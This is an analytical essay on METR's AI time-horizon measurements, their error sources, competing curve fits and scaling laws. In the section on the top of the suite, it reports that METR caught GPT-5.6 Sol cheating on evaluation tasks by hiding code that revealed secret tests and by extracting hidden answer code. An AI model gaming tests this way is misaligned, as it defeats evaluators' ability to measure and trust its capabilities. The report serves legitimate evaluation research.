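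The critique is right that a horizon adds little information to a total score, but the trend isn't a tautology. If models had gone a year without passing any more tasks, no formula would have made their horizons grow. Longer tasks also turned out to be harder for models, which METR could not have guaranteed in advance. A pocket calculator, for instance, multiplies eight-digit numbers as reliably as two-digit ones, so the time a person needs for a multiplication barely predicts whether the calculator will get it right. METR did choose to report h instead of ln h, which makes steady progress appear as exponential growth.

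### Is the exponential a fact about people?

One argument for preferring the logarithm is that the time people need grows exponentially with a task's difficulty. An adult who knows the multiplication tables can instantly answer a question that takes a young child a minute. A doctoral student might need an hour for an exam question that would take the same adult weeks of study, but few people would say that the student is hundreds of times better at mathematics.

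Psychologists who time people on test questions find much the same pattern. The times are roughly lognormal, which means that their logarithms form a bell curve. A common model of these times is

ln(time) = difficulty − ability + random variation

Under this model, one more unit of difficulty multiplies everyone's time by the same factor, and one more unit of ability divides it by that factor. METR's data look broadly consistent with this. METR's staff completed tasks from its codebase about ten times faster than outside contractors did, and about 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's estimated true length.

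The limitations note by a METR author suggests why time horizons might rise exponentially. Buying groceries consists of driving to the shop, shopping and driving back, and each of these consists of smaller actions. If every task is made of three tasks from the level below, and the simplest take one second, then a task ten levels up takes 3^10 seconds, or about 16 hours. A model that climbed one level a year would triple its horizon every year.

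If this is right, time horizons rise exponentially because of how long people take on hard tasks, and AI progress may be steady. The lognormal pattern doesn't quite prove this. It shows that people's times differ by multiples, which makes a logarithmic scale convenient, but difficulty has no unit of its own, so we can't confirm that each doubling in time is an equal step in difficulty.

Nguyen and Fithian tested a related assumption, that the difficulty of tasks for AI rises in a straight line with log time. They refitted METR's results for 26 models using a flexible curve that only had to keep rising. Difficulty was close to linear in log time over most of the range, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their curve also predicted held-out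 results better than METR's formula.

So even the logarithm of the horizon isn't an exact interval scale. If a model's ability grew steadily, its horizon would rise faster through the flat stretch. The best models crossed that stretch between GPT-4, with a horizon of about 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of about an hour in early 2025, so some of the apparent speed of progress in those two years may come from the tasks.

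### Hours as a measure of progress

Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 has one of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the 426 minutes added by this one upgrade would be more progress than all earlier work in computing and AI combined, which would be odd. On a logarithmic scale, the upgrade was about 1.3 doublings, compared with about 14 doublings between one second and 293 minutes.

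The figure for Opus 4.6 is noisy and above the previous trend, and on the 80% horizon the upgrade added only about 40% as much as everything before it. But more precise measurements wouldn't remove the problem, because in any series that keeps doubling, each doubling adds as much as everything before it. The same reading also implies, strangely, that an engineer who passed 75% of METR's suite would be about three times as capable as one who passed 65%.

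The best reply is that employers pay for work by the hour. Someone who can do a two-day job is often worth about twice as much as someone who can only do a one-day job, regardless of their relative intelligence. On this view, the horizon measures economic usefulness, and its exponential growth is real growth in something people care about.

This is a reasonable defence of measuring in hours, but usefulness doesn't seem to be proportional to the horizon either. When a model's horizon doubles, it may need help half as often, but it will have written about twice as much code each time it gets stuck, and its mistakes will be more complicated. The METR author guesses that a doubling might speed up work on long tasks by a factor of only about 1.2. OpenAI tested its models on a set of paid freelance software jobs and found that a job's price did not correlate with the model's chance of success.

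Agents also succeed less often on work inside AI companies than the suite would suggest. With a 12-hour horizon and a β of 0.6, a model should pass about 70% of three-hour tasks and 60% of six-hour ones. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded on 46% of its own research tasks that take two to four hours, and on 35% of those that take four to eight. The models and tasks differ from METR's, so the comparison isn't a direct check.

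METR has also tried measuring in money rather than time. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. METR tested it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where human contributors spend roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. Measuring in money avoids the question of how long a task "really" takes, but these results come from one contest, and METR calls the estimate of human costs very uncertain.

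### How wrong the numbers could be

In March 2026, METR published an analysis of the errors in its time horizons. It had just fixed a mistake that made the fitted curves too shallow, and the fix lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. In the analysis, METR varied the other choices behind the figures, focusing on Opus 4.6, the model nearest the top of the suite.

| Version of the analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
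|---|---|
| METR's standard fit | 11 h 59 min |
| Perfect scores on all tasks under 15 minutes | about 9 h |
| One slope shared by all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Correction for noisy task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the noise correction | 5 h 20 min |

METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in its time horizons. A different but equally reasonable set of tasks could often double or halve a horizon. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy" and reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6.

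A few tasks can greatly affect a measured time horizon. During 2025 the best models' horizons rose from one hour to about four, and *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks of those lengths in the original suite. Many of the HCAST tasks in that range were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning problems, which AI companies had their own reasons to train on. The drop from about 12 hours to 7 when METR removed the public tasks came mostly from a few research problems, including one that Opus 4.6 always solved and Opus 4.5 never did. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these problems.

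The estimated horizon also depends on the choice of curve. METR tried about a dozen alternatives, including curves with thicker tails and some with no fixed formula. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The version that best predicted results on held-out tasks gave every model the same slope.

For the second row of the table, METR edited the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the edit could only improve the model's results. The drop comes from fitting a logistic curve. A steep curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make it fit the data poorly. With those failures included, the best fit is a shallower curve, which falls to 50% at a longer task length. The suite also has no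 tasks longer than 30 hours whose failures would pull the curve down. Removing the short failures makes the curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours, which is closer to what one would expect from a better model.

The short tasks may also separate weak models from strong ones less sharply than the long tasks do. A single slope fitted to both groups falls between the slopes that suit each, and removing the failures on short tasks lets it fit the long ones better. This could have made progress seem faster as models moved from the short tasks to the long ones. The ECI's apparent speed-up in 2024 may have a similar explanation, so the time horizon may not independently confirm it.

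Errors in the task lengths probably inflate the longest horizons. When METR's staff estimate a length instead of measuring it, about 80% of their estimates are within a factor of four of the true value. If ten tasks each take ten hours and someone guesses their lengths with errors of this size, some could be labeled as 25 hours, and a model that passes those gets too much credit. METR's rough correction lowers the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but the right reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

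Other errors make the horizons too low. METR ignores people's failed attempts, although a failure after five hours suggests that the task takes longer than five hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that counting failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, so it is hard to say whether the published figures are too high or too low overall.

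The doubling time is more robust. ErnestScribbler's estimates of it changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If METR had overestimated every task's length by a factor of two, correcting the error would halve every horizon but leave the doubling time unchanged. Errors that grow with task length are a bigger problem because they can distort the trend. For example, if METR's more skilled contractors tended to get the harder tasks, the long tasks would look too short, and the trend would be too shallow. ErnestScribbler had no data to test this. New tasks can also change the trend. When METR moved from its original 170 tasks to 228, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

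### The top of the suite

METR can locate a model's horizon only if the suite has tasks that the model usually passes and tasks that it usually fails. By 2026, the suite had few tasks that the best models usually failed. In May, METR reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite. The lower bound is good evidence that Mythos Preview did very well on the suite, but not that its horizon was 16 hours rather than 60.

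GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR (2026) evaluated in June, added another problem. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software setup. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts:

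| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. The top of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three values a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models.

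METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. The models did worse on tasks that required judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

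## Can the data tell an exponential from an S-curve or from faster growth?

We can't yet tell from the data. At least four curve shapes fit METR's time horizons about equally well, and their forecasts of when AI will reach the same milestone differ by years. The models of 2026 exceeded one S-curve, which levelled off at a time horizon of a few hours. Progress probably sped up in 2024, but the size of the change is uncertain, and the measurements that seem to confirm it share some of the same flaws.

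### Why early data can't show a ceiling

A quantity y on an S-curve with ceiling L grows at this percentage rate:

growth rate = k(1 − y/L)

On a logistic S-curve, a quantity y grows at a relative rate of k(1 − y/ceiling), where k is the rate it would have with no ceiling. When y is 10, the growth rate is 0.990k if the ceiling is 1,000 and 0.999k if the ceiling is 10,000, a difference of less than 1%. Nobody can measure the growth of time horizons nearly that precisely. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the estimated rate of progress since 2023 rose by 20% after METR changed its tasks and testing software.

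The two curves stay close for a long time. If y doubles every four months at first, the curve with the lower ceiling takes a little over two years to climb from 10 to 500, where it is steepest. By then the curve with the higher ceiling has reached about 900, and a pure exponential has reached 990. In general, an S-curve at its steepest point is about one doubling below the exponential it first followed. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon is much wider than that, running from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, or about three and a half doublings. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Even so, a trend could be halfway up an S-curve without a forecaster noticing.

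### An S-curve that levelled off too early

In its original paper, METR tried an S-curve and reported that the steepest point would lie far in the future. Ge, Bastani and Bastani disagreed in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026). They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Their curve was steepest on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper came out, so on this curve growth was already slowing.

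They compared several curves by mean squared error, the average squared gap between the curve and the measured horizons:

| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| One S-curve | 27 |
| Two S-curves multiplied together | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Two flexible curves multiplied together | 512 |
| Two exponentials multiplied together | 2,875 |

The single S-curve has a typical miss of about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential. But as Ge and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison isn't fair, because the fits optimise different things. They chose the S-curve that minimises squared error in the horizon itself, which is also how the table scores it. METR fits a line to the logarithms of the horizons, so a 10% error counts the same for a weak model as for a strong one. The multiplied curves come from fitting passes and failures on individual tasks.

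Scoring in squared minutes nearly ignores the early models, which provide most of the evidence for a long exponential. A curve that misses a 150-minute horizon by 10% is off by 15 minutes, which adds 225 to the total squared error. A curve that predicts 8 minutes for GPT-4, twice its actual horizon, adds only 16. The S-curve also has one more parameter than the exponential, and with only 15 models, Ge and colleagues had too little data to set some aside for testing predictions.

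Their other proposal is more interesting. They treat the horizon as the product of two technologies, the base model and the "reasoning" that developers began training into models in 2024:

h = γ₁ · B(t) · (1 + γ₂ · R(t))

B and R are S-curves in time, γ₁ and γ₂ set their sizes, and R counts only for reasoning models. In the fit, base models improved fastest around 21 November 2024, and reasoning was projected to improve fastest on 6 June 2026. Ge and colleagues also prove that when several S-curves with evenly spaced steepest points are multiplied together, the product grows exponentially at first, then by a shrinking percentage as the components level off one after another, and finally stops growing. Early on, it looks like a single exponential. If this describes AI, exponential growth continues only while new breakthroughs keep arriving, and a curve fit can't show whether another one as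 large as reasoning is coming.

The single S-curve implied a ceiling that could be tested against later models. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its height at the steepest point, which this curve reached in June 2025. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 91 minutes that April and GPT-5 had one of 137 minutes that August, so the curve's height in June was between those values and its ceiling was about 3 to 4.5 hours. METR measured later models on its revised suite, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion gives about 5 to 7 hours.

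Claude Opus 4.6, released in the same month as the paper, had a horizon of about 12 hours. That alone wasn't conclusive, since its interval began at 5 hours and METR's harshest correction reduced the estimate to 5 hours 20 minutes. But Claude Mythos Preview later had a horizon of "at least 16 hours", and GPT-5.6 Sol had one of 11.3 hours even when every attempt that involved cheating was counted as a failure. These measurements are noisy too, but all three are very unlikely to be so far above the true values, so the ceiling was almost certainly too low.

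*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* puts this curve at the top of a list of misplaced S-curves. The list also includes United Nations projections for countries with falling birth rates, which repeatedly predicted that the fall was about to slow. This is a little unfair to Ge and colleagues, who called continued exponential growth plausible and said they aimed to show how fragile the forecasts were, not to make a rigorous one of their own. Their two-part curve also stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and only then flattens, so most of the models that contradicted the single S-curve provide little evidence about the two-part one. METR's November 2026 update found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, which is some evidence against the two-part curve.

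### Four shapes for the same data

A post on the forum LessWrong, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, makes a fairer comparison by fitting every shape to the same passes and failures in the same way. Its statistical model resembles the one behind the ECI, except that a task's difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time people need to complete it. Tasks of equal length can still differ in difficulty, which METR's formula doesn't allow for. The post tries four paths for ability over time, and a straight line again means exponential growth in hours.

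| Path of ability | Horizon of one month, mean date | Horizon of 125 years, mean date | 95% interval for 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never | none |

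The 125-year threshold comes from AI Futures, a forecasting group that associates it with fully automated coding. The four paths predict held-out results about equally well, so these data give no basis for choosing between December 2029, July 2032 and never. The intervals are also too narrow, because the analysis treats METR's estimates of human completion times as exact.

The data do contain some information about the curve's shape. The power law could have bent either way, and the fit favored faster growth over slower growth. The straight line's estimated doubling time is 4.3 months (interval 3.7 to 5.1), close to METR's. The post also fits a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date, but the estimated date hardly moved from the starting assumption, so the data contained almost no information about it.

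Thomas Kwa of METR replied that METR has results going back to GPT-2, and guessed that only the straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period well. The author then refitted the four curves with the older models included. They still scored about equally, though none fit well around a bend in mid-2024, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out.

The post also claimed that METR's 80% horizons were too long by roughly a factor of ten, which led to a longer debate with METR's staff about what "80% success on one-hour tasks" should mean. Suppose a model's chances on three one-hour tasks are 99%, 80% and 10%. It succeeds 80% of the time on the middle task, which the post calls the "typical" definition. On a task picked at random, the "marginal" definition, it succeeds only 63% of the time, because the hard task lowers the average more than the easy one raises it. For Claude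 3.7 Sonnet, the post gave a typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes, while METR had published 15 minutes.

The marginal definition is more useful to someone about to give a model a task, and METR's staff agreed. But Kwa argued that METR's figure is already close to marginal. METR fits one curve through both easy and hard tasks of a given length, so the variation in difficulty makes the curve shallower and shortens the 80% horizon. The author withdrew the claim that METR computes the typical horizon, but maintained that METR's number doesn't clearly match either definition.

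Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built a Bayesian model using the marginal definition, and it gave recent models 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suggested that the discrepancy arises because METR has only a guess at the human time for many tasks, and *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* counts errors in those guesses as real differences in difficulty. This would exaggerate the variation between tasks and shorten the marginal horizon. His explanation is plausible and makes the claimed factor of ten doubtful, though nobody in the exchange settled the true figure.

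Even a large error of this kind would change forecasts less than the choice of curve does. Switching from typical to marginal moves the forecast date for a one-month horizon at 80% success from February 2029 to October 2030 if growth is exponential, and from February 2028 to January 2029 if it is quadratic.

### The case for growth that speeds up

Some forecasters expect the horizon to grow superexponentially, whatever the present data look like. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives the usual reason. A system that can plan and correct its mistakes well enough for tasks that take weeks should also manage tasks that take months, since these need much the same skills. Doubling the horizon from one year to two might therefore need almost no new skills, even if doubling it from one week to two is hard.

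A fully general system would have no maximum task length, so its horizon would be infinite. A horizon that grows exponentially is still finite at any date, so the doublings must speed up before such a system can exist. Kwa, who co-wrote METR's original paper, considers this a good argument that growth will eventually be superexponential.

"Eventually" leaves a lot of room. Suppose that the next doubling takes four months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for infinitely many doublings is

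4 + 4(0.9) + 4(0.9)² + … = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

If each doubling takes 2% less time than the last, the total is 200 months, or nearly 17 years. Telling 10% from 2% would require measuring several doublings accurately, and METR's error bars are much too wide for that. The same difficulty affects AI Futures' forecasts. METR notes that one parameter controlling how superexponential the growth is can move their date for the first AI that automates coding anywhere from 2028 to 2050.

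METR's horizon requires the same success rate from models at every task length, but people also fail more often as tasks get longer. A curve fitted to the results of the people METR hired puts their success rate at about 22% on 16-hour tasks and about 3% on month-long tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore proposes a different horizon, the task length at which people become more reliable than the model. For GPT-5, that was about 4.5 hours, compared with a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes.

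In METR's formula, each success curve has a 50% horizon h and a slope β. Setting the log-odds of the model (m) equal to those of people (p) gives the length t at which the curves cross:

ln t = (β_m ln h_m − β_p ln h_p) / (β_m − β_p)

The model is more reliable than people on tasks shorter than this length, and less reliable on longer ones. Recent models have longer 50% horizons than METR's human testers, but the models' success rates fall more steeply as tasks get longer. As a model's slope approaches the human one, the denominator approaches zero and the crossing point moves towards infinity. An infinite value means that the model is more reliable than these testers at every length.

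Measured this way, the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. The post also compared an exponential with a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, using a criterion that penalises extra parameters. The curve that reaches infinity got 99% of the weight for the human-relative horizon, while the exponential got 55% for METR's 50% horizon. So the choice of horizon can change which curve gets more weight, even for the same AI models.

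METR then released its results for Claude Opus 4.5, which gave the model a human-relative horizon of 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years, compared with 440 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The author warned against taking this figure seriously. The formula divides by the difference between the model's slope (0.40) and the human slope (0.38), which is so small that changing the model's slope to 0.41 would cut the horizon roughly a thousandfold.

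The human results are also a weak standard, since METR has said that its testers had too little incentive to finish long tasks. If people had completed 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of 22%, Opus 4.5's horizon would have been 36 minutes, slightly shorter than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 39. The author replies that better human results would only delay the date when models overtake people at every length, from September to December 2026, or to April 2027 if people had completed 80%.

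That reply assumes that models' slopes are approaching the human one, but the trend in slopes is noisy. A commenter listed the ratio of 50% to 80% horizons for successive models, which depends only on the slope, and saw no consistent direction. The author's regression did find an upward trend among OpenAI's models, but METR's later analysis found that giving every model the same slope predicted held-out results best, which would mean that slopes aren't converging on the human one. A model's fitted slope can also become shallower because it makes more careless mistakes on short tasks, and Opus 4.5 was slightly worse than its predecessors on those. A measure that can go to infinity because of careless mistakes is poor evidence about the shape of progress. Comparing models with people is still a good idea, but the people need a proper incentive to finish.

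### How long to expect a trend to last

Because the data contain so little information, one could ask how long trends usually last instead of choosing a curve. Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* argues that someone who knows nothing about a process should expect it to continue for about as long as it already has. For example, a geyser that last erupted ten minutes ago will probably erupt again soon, while one that last erupted 100,000 years ago almost certainly won't erupt in the next hour.

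The mathematics assumes that we come across the process at a random point in its life. There is then an even chance that we are in the first half, so the median remaining time equals the time elapsed. More generally, a process that has lasted a years will end within another r years if we have arrived in the last r/(a + r) of its life, which gives

P(ends within r years) = r / (a + r)

Alexander dates the present era of AI scaling from 2019, so the trend had lasted seven years. That gives a 2/9, or 22%, chance that it ends within two more. His main point is that anyone who predicts that AI progress is about to level off should either have a model of what drives it or explain why this default is wrong.

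That is a fair demand, but the 22% depends heavily on when the trend is taken to have started. Counting from GPT-1, which he dates to 2017, gives 18%, and counting from the spring of 2024, when the growth rate may have changed, gives 50%. The formula also covers any change in the trend, so the 22% includes the possibility that progress gets faster. Finally, the formula assumes that people notice a trend at a random point in its life. METR's chart became famous after years of rapid growth, and a trend that people notice only after it has run for a long time is probably further through its life than the formula assumes.

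Alexander's examples are also all cases where people predicted a slowdown too early. Von Foerster's population curve shows the opposite mistake. It fitted nearly two thousand years of data, so by the rule it should have held for a very long time, but growth fell below the curve within about 40 years. Demographers who understood why birth rates fall had a much better basis for a forecast than the length of the trend.

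### Did progress speed up in 2024?

The evidence for a change in 2024 comes mainly from Epoch AI. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* took the 17 models that set a new record on the ECI between December 2021 and December 2025, and compared a single straight line with two lines that meet at a bend. The bend fit best at 8 April 2024. Before that date the top score rose by 8.3 points per year, and afterwards it rose by 15.5 points per year, 1.85 times as fast.

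Epoch AI then repeated the fit on randomly resampled data. The bent line fit better than the straight one in about 90% of the resamples by one standard criterion and about 80% by a stricter one. The 90% interval for the speed-up was 1.3 to 3.1 times. A similar analysis of METR's horizons found a speed-up of 40%, starting in October 2024. Neither analysis tested whether a smooth acceleration fits better than a sudden bend.

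Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight shapes, ranging from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity. Epoch AI fitted each shape to the earliest data, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added another observation and repeated the process. It tested the shapes on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. The WeirdML index showed no acceleration, but the other three measures showed strong evidence of it. For those three, the best fit was separate lines for models with and without reasoning, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves did about as well, so the data don't show whether progress shifted to a faster steady rate or is still accelerating.

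The benchmarks themselves might have caused the bend, because the newer ones have steeper slopes. If the ECI's fit didn't correct for this at all, steady progress would look like a speed-up of about 1.5 times, well within Epoch AI's interval. The fit estimates each benchmark's slope to correct for this, so a complete failure is unlikely, but a partial one is quite possible.

The cross-checks may have similar problems. Total scores on METR's suite began rising faster around when models moved from its very short tasks to the longer ones, which probably separate models more sharply. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes would have added to the effect. Only one of the main benchmarks in the mathematics index dates from before 2024, and its slope is shallower than the others'. WeirdML is the measure least exposed to this problem, because it is a single benchmark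 with no join between old and new tests, and it is the only one without a bend.

Epoch AI has another explanation for the WeirdML result. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and developers haven't focused their training on similar tasks. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a modest change. Both explanations fit the four measures, so these data can't show which is right.

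Growth may have sped up too early for reasoning models to explain it. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the bend in the ECI ends on 19 August 2024, and OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1-preview, on 12 September. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* finds the same problem in METR's data, where a bent line puts the change in February or March and several models that don't use reasoning are already on the faster trend. Epoch AI's method may be partly responsible for the early date, because it required the two fitted lines to meet. If reasoning models caused a sudden jump, the fitted line would have to start rising faster before they were released. The early date would then be an artefact, but there could still have been a real change later in the year.

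A real speed-up of some size is more likely than a benchmark artefact, since three of the four measures show it and an artefact would have to affect all three. But the measures overlap too much to count as independent confirmations, and nearly all the evidence comes from mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers automatically and developers have trained models hardest. The speed-up may also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons went from growing about threefold a year to about tenfold, and predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, which developers used to create reasoning models) takes up a sizable share of computing budgets and can no longer expand so quickly.

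### Has it sped up again?

High scores in 2026 led to claims of another acceleration. Todd reports that Opus 4.6 was slightly above the post-2024 trend at 50% success, but on or slightly below it at 80%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) concluded that the apparent acceleration might be real or a statistical artefact. After METR published its figure for Mythos Preview, Marcus pointed out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the model was not far off trend on the ECI, which covers a broader range of tasks. The record ECI score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 166 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 15 points a year, the same rate as after the 2024 bend.

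Evidence from inside Anthropic suggests a faster rate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes a report by METR, which examined the company's internal data between August and October 2026. Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on the company's own version of the ECI. METR attributed most of the current speed-up to the use of AI in research. It also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the ratio.

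Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that unreleased models make it hard to maintain that progress was unchanged apart from a single jump at Mythos, though public models alone still allow that reading. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, replies that Anthropic had been behind and was partly catching up, which would make its own curve steeper without making the industry's leading models improve any faster. That fits the steady ECI record, but it can't explain unreleased models that are better than anything public.

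Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Naam also points to AI agents working inside OpenAI. The length of the research tasks they complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted.

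## Do scaling laws or theories of growth fix the shape?

A theory of what drives progress might determine the shape of the curve even though curve fitting can't. The best-tested theory relates training compute to how well a model predicts text, but it doesn't cover performance on tasks or the timing of progress. A second theory describes what happens when AI speeds up AI research. It allows almost any shape, depending on how strong the feedback is, and the first estimates of that strength are too rough to rule much out.

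### Compute and prediction error

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. A scaling law relates the loss L to the training compute C:

L = E + A·C^(−α)

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest of the loss is the reducible error, and α sets how fast it shrinks as compute grows. If α is 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible error by 10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.891, which removes about 11% of it. The next tenfold increase removes about 11% of what is left. At that rate, halving the reducible error takes about a million times the compute.

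Suppose that E is 1.7 and a model's loss is 2.0, so its reducible error is 0.3. With ten times the compute, the reducible error falls to 0.267 and the loss to 1.967. The typical probability that the model gives to the correct next piece of text rises from 13.5% to 14.0%. We can't tell from the formula whether the improved model can fix a bug that the old one couldn't.

The exponent depends on the assumed floor. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI fitted an exponent of about 0.05 with no floor. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind included a floor, and their fit implies an exponent of about 0.15, so that ten times the compute removes about 30% of the reducible loss. The two teams also trained their models differently, but the floor explains part of the gap. If less of the loss is reducible, that part must shrink faster to produce the same improvement. Like the ceiling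 of an S-curve, the floor is hard to estimate from data that are far from it.

These laws describe pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Much of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) says that scaling laws for that stage remain largely unpublished.

### From prediction error to tasks

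Attempts to predict benchmark scores from compute have had mixed results. Owen's *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024), the main early test, used smaller models to predict the scores of models with about ten times the compute. It covers only models from before reasoning training. Its predictions of the average score across a collection of hard tasks had a mean error of 6 percentage points. For individual tasks the mean error was 18 points, so a model predicted to score 40% could easily score 22% or 58%. The average score was easier to predict because errors on different tasks partly cancelled out.

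Later that year, Schaeffer and colleagues explained part of the difficulty for multiple-choice tests. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 20% and the most likely wrong answer 15%. After more training, the probabilities are 30% and 35%. The model's loss on the right answer has fallen, as the scaling law predicts, but it now picks the wrong one. To predict the score, a forecaster would also need to know how the probabilities of the wrong answers change with compute, which a law for the average loss doesn't describe.

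More recent work hasn't solved the problem. Lourie, Hu and Cho reviewed existing data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. In the others, performance jumped suddenly, got worse with scale or followed no clear trend. Small changes to the experimental setup could change which pattern appeared.

General scores are more predictable, as Owen's results would suggest. Cunningham and colleagues regressed the ECI on the natural logarithm of training compute and got a coefficient of about 6.5, or about 15 points for each tenfold increase in compute. They describe the relationship as close to a straight line over many orders of magnitude.

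That slope is probably too steep as an estimate of what compute alone does. Models trained with more compute also tend to be newer and use better algorithms, so a simple regression counts gains from better algorithms as gains from compute. The LLaMA generations, each trained with a single recipe, gave only about 7 to 11 points. The regression also depends on outside estimates of compute, which are uncertain for models released since 2024. A straight line on the ECI is also only as meaningful as the index's units.

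### Why compute doesn't give dates

Even with a perfect law relating compute to task performance, a forecaster who wanted to plot performance over time would still have to predict how fast effective compute grows. That growth depends on several things that can change separately.

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that each year computation per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5, spending on hardware by 2.5, and algorithmic efficiency by 3. Together these multiply effective compute by 11.25 a year, which they round down to 10. They conclude that such growth could produce linear progress in capability, exponential progress or anything in between. Progress is linear if each new ability takes ten times the effective compute of the last, and exponential if new abilities arrive in proportion to effective compute.

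The hardware trend has lasted six decades. The spending trend can't last nearly that long, because ten more years of it would multiply spending by about 9,500, more than the world economy could pay for. When it will slow depends on investors, power supplies and revenue, none of which a scaling law predicts.

Data are harder to forecast because so little is public. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no estimates of what AI companies spend on data. They think better filtering of internet text is probably a one-time gain, but AI systems might help produce much more of the material used in later training. Researchers also disagree about whether to count data separately. Some argue that most apparent algorithmic progress comes from better data.

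Algorithmic progress is still the least certain factor. Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates that range from 1.5 times a year for small models to 10 times a year for the whole training process.

These factors also affect one another. Many algorithmic improvements, like the Transformer, pay off more at large scale, so they would be worth less if compute stopped growing. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example:

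capability = min(A, T) · T

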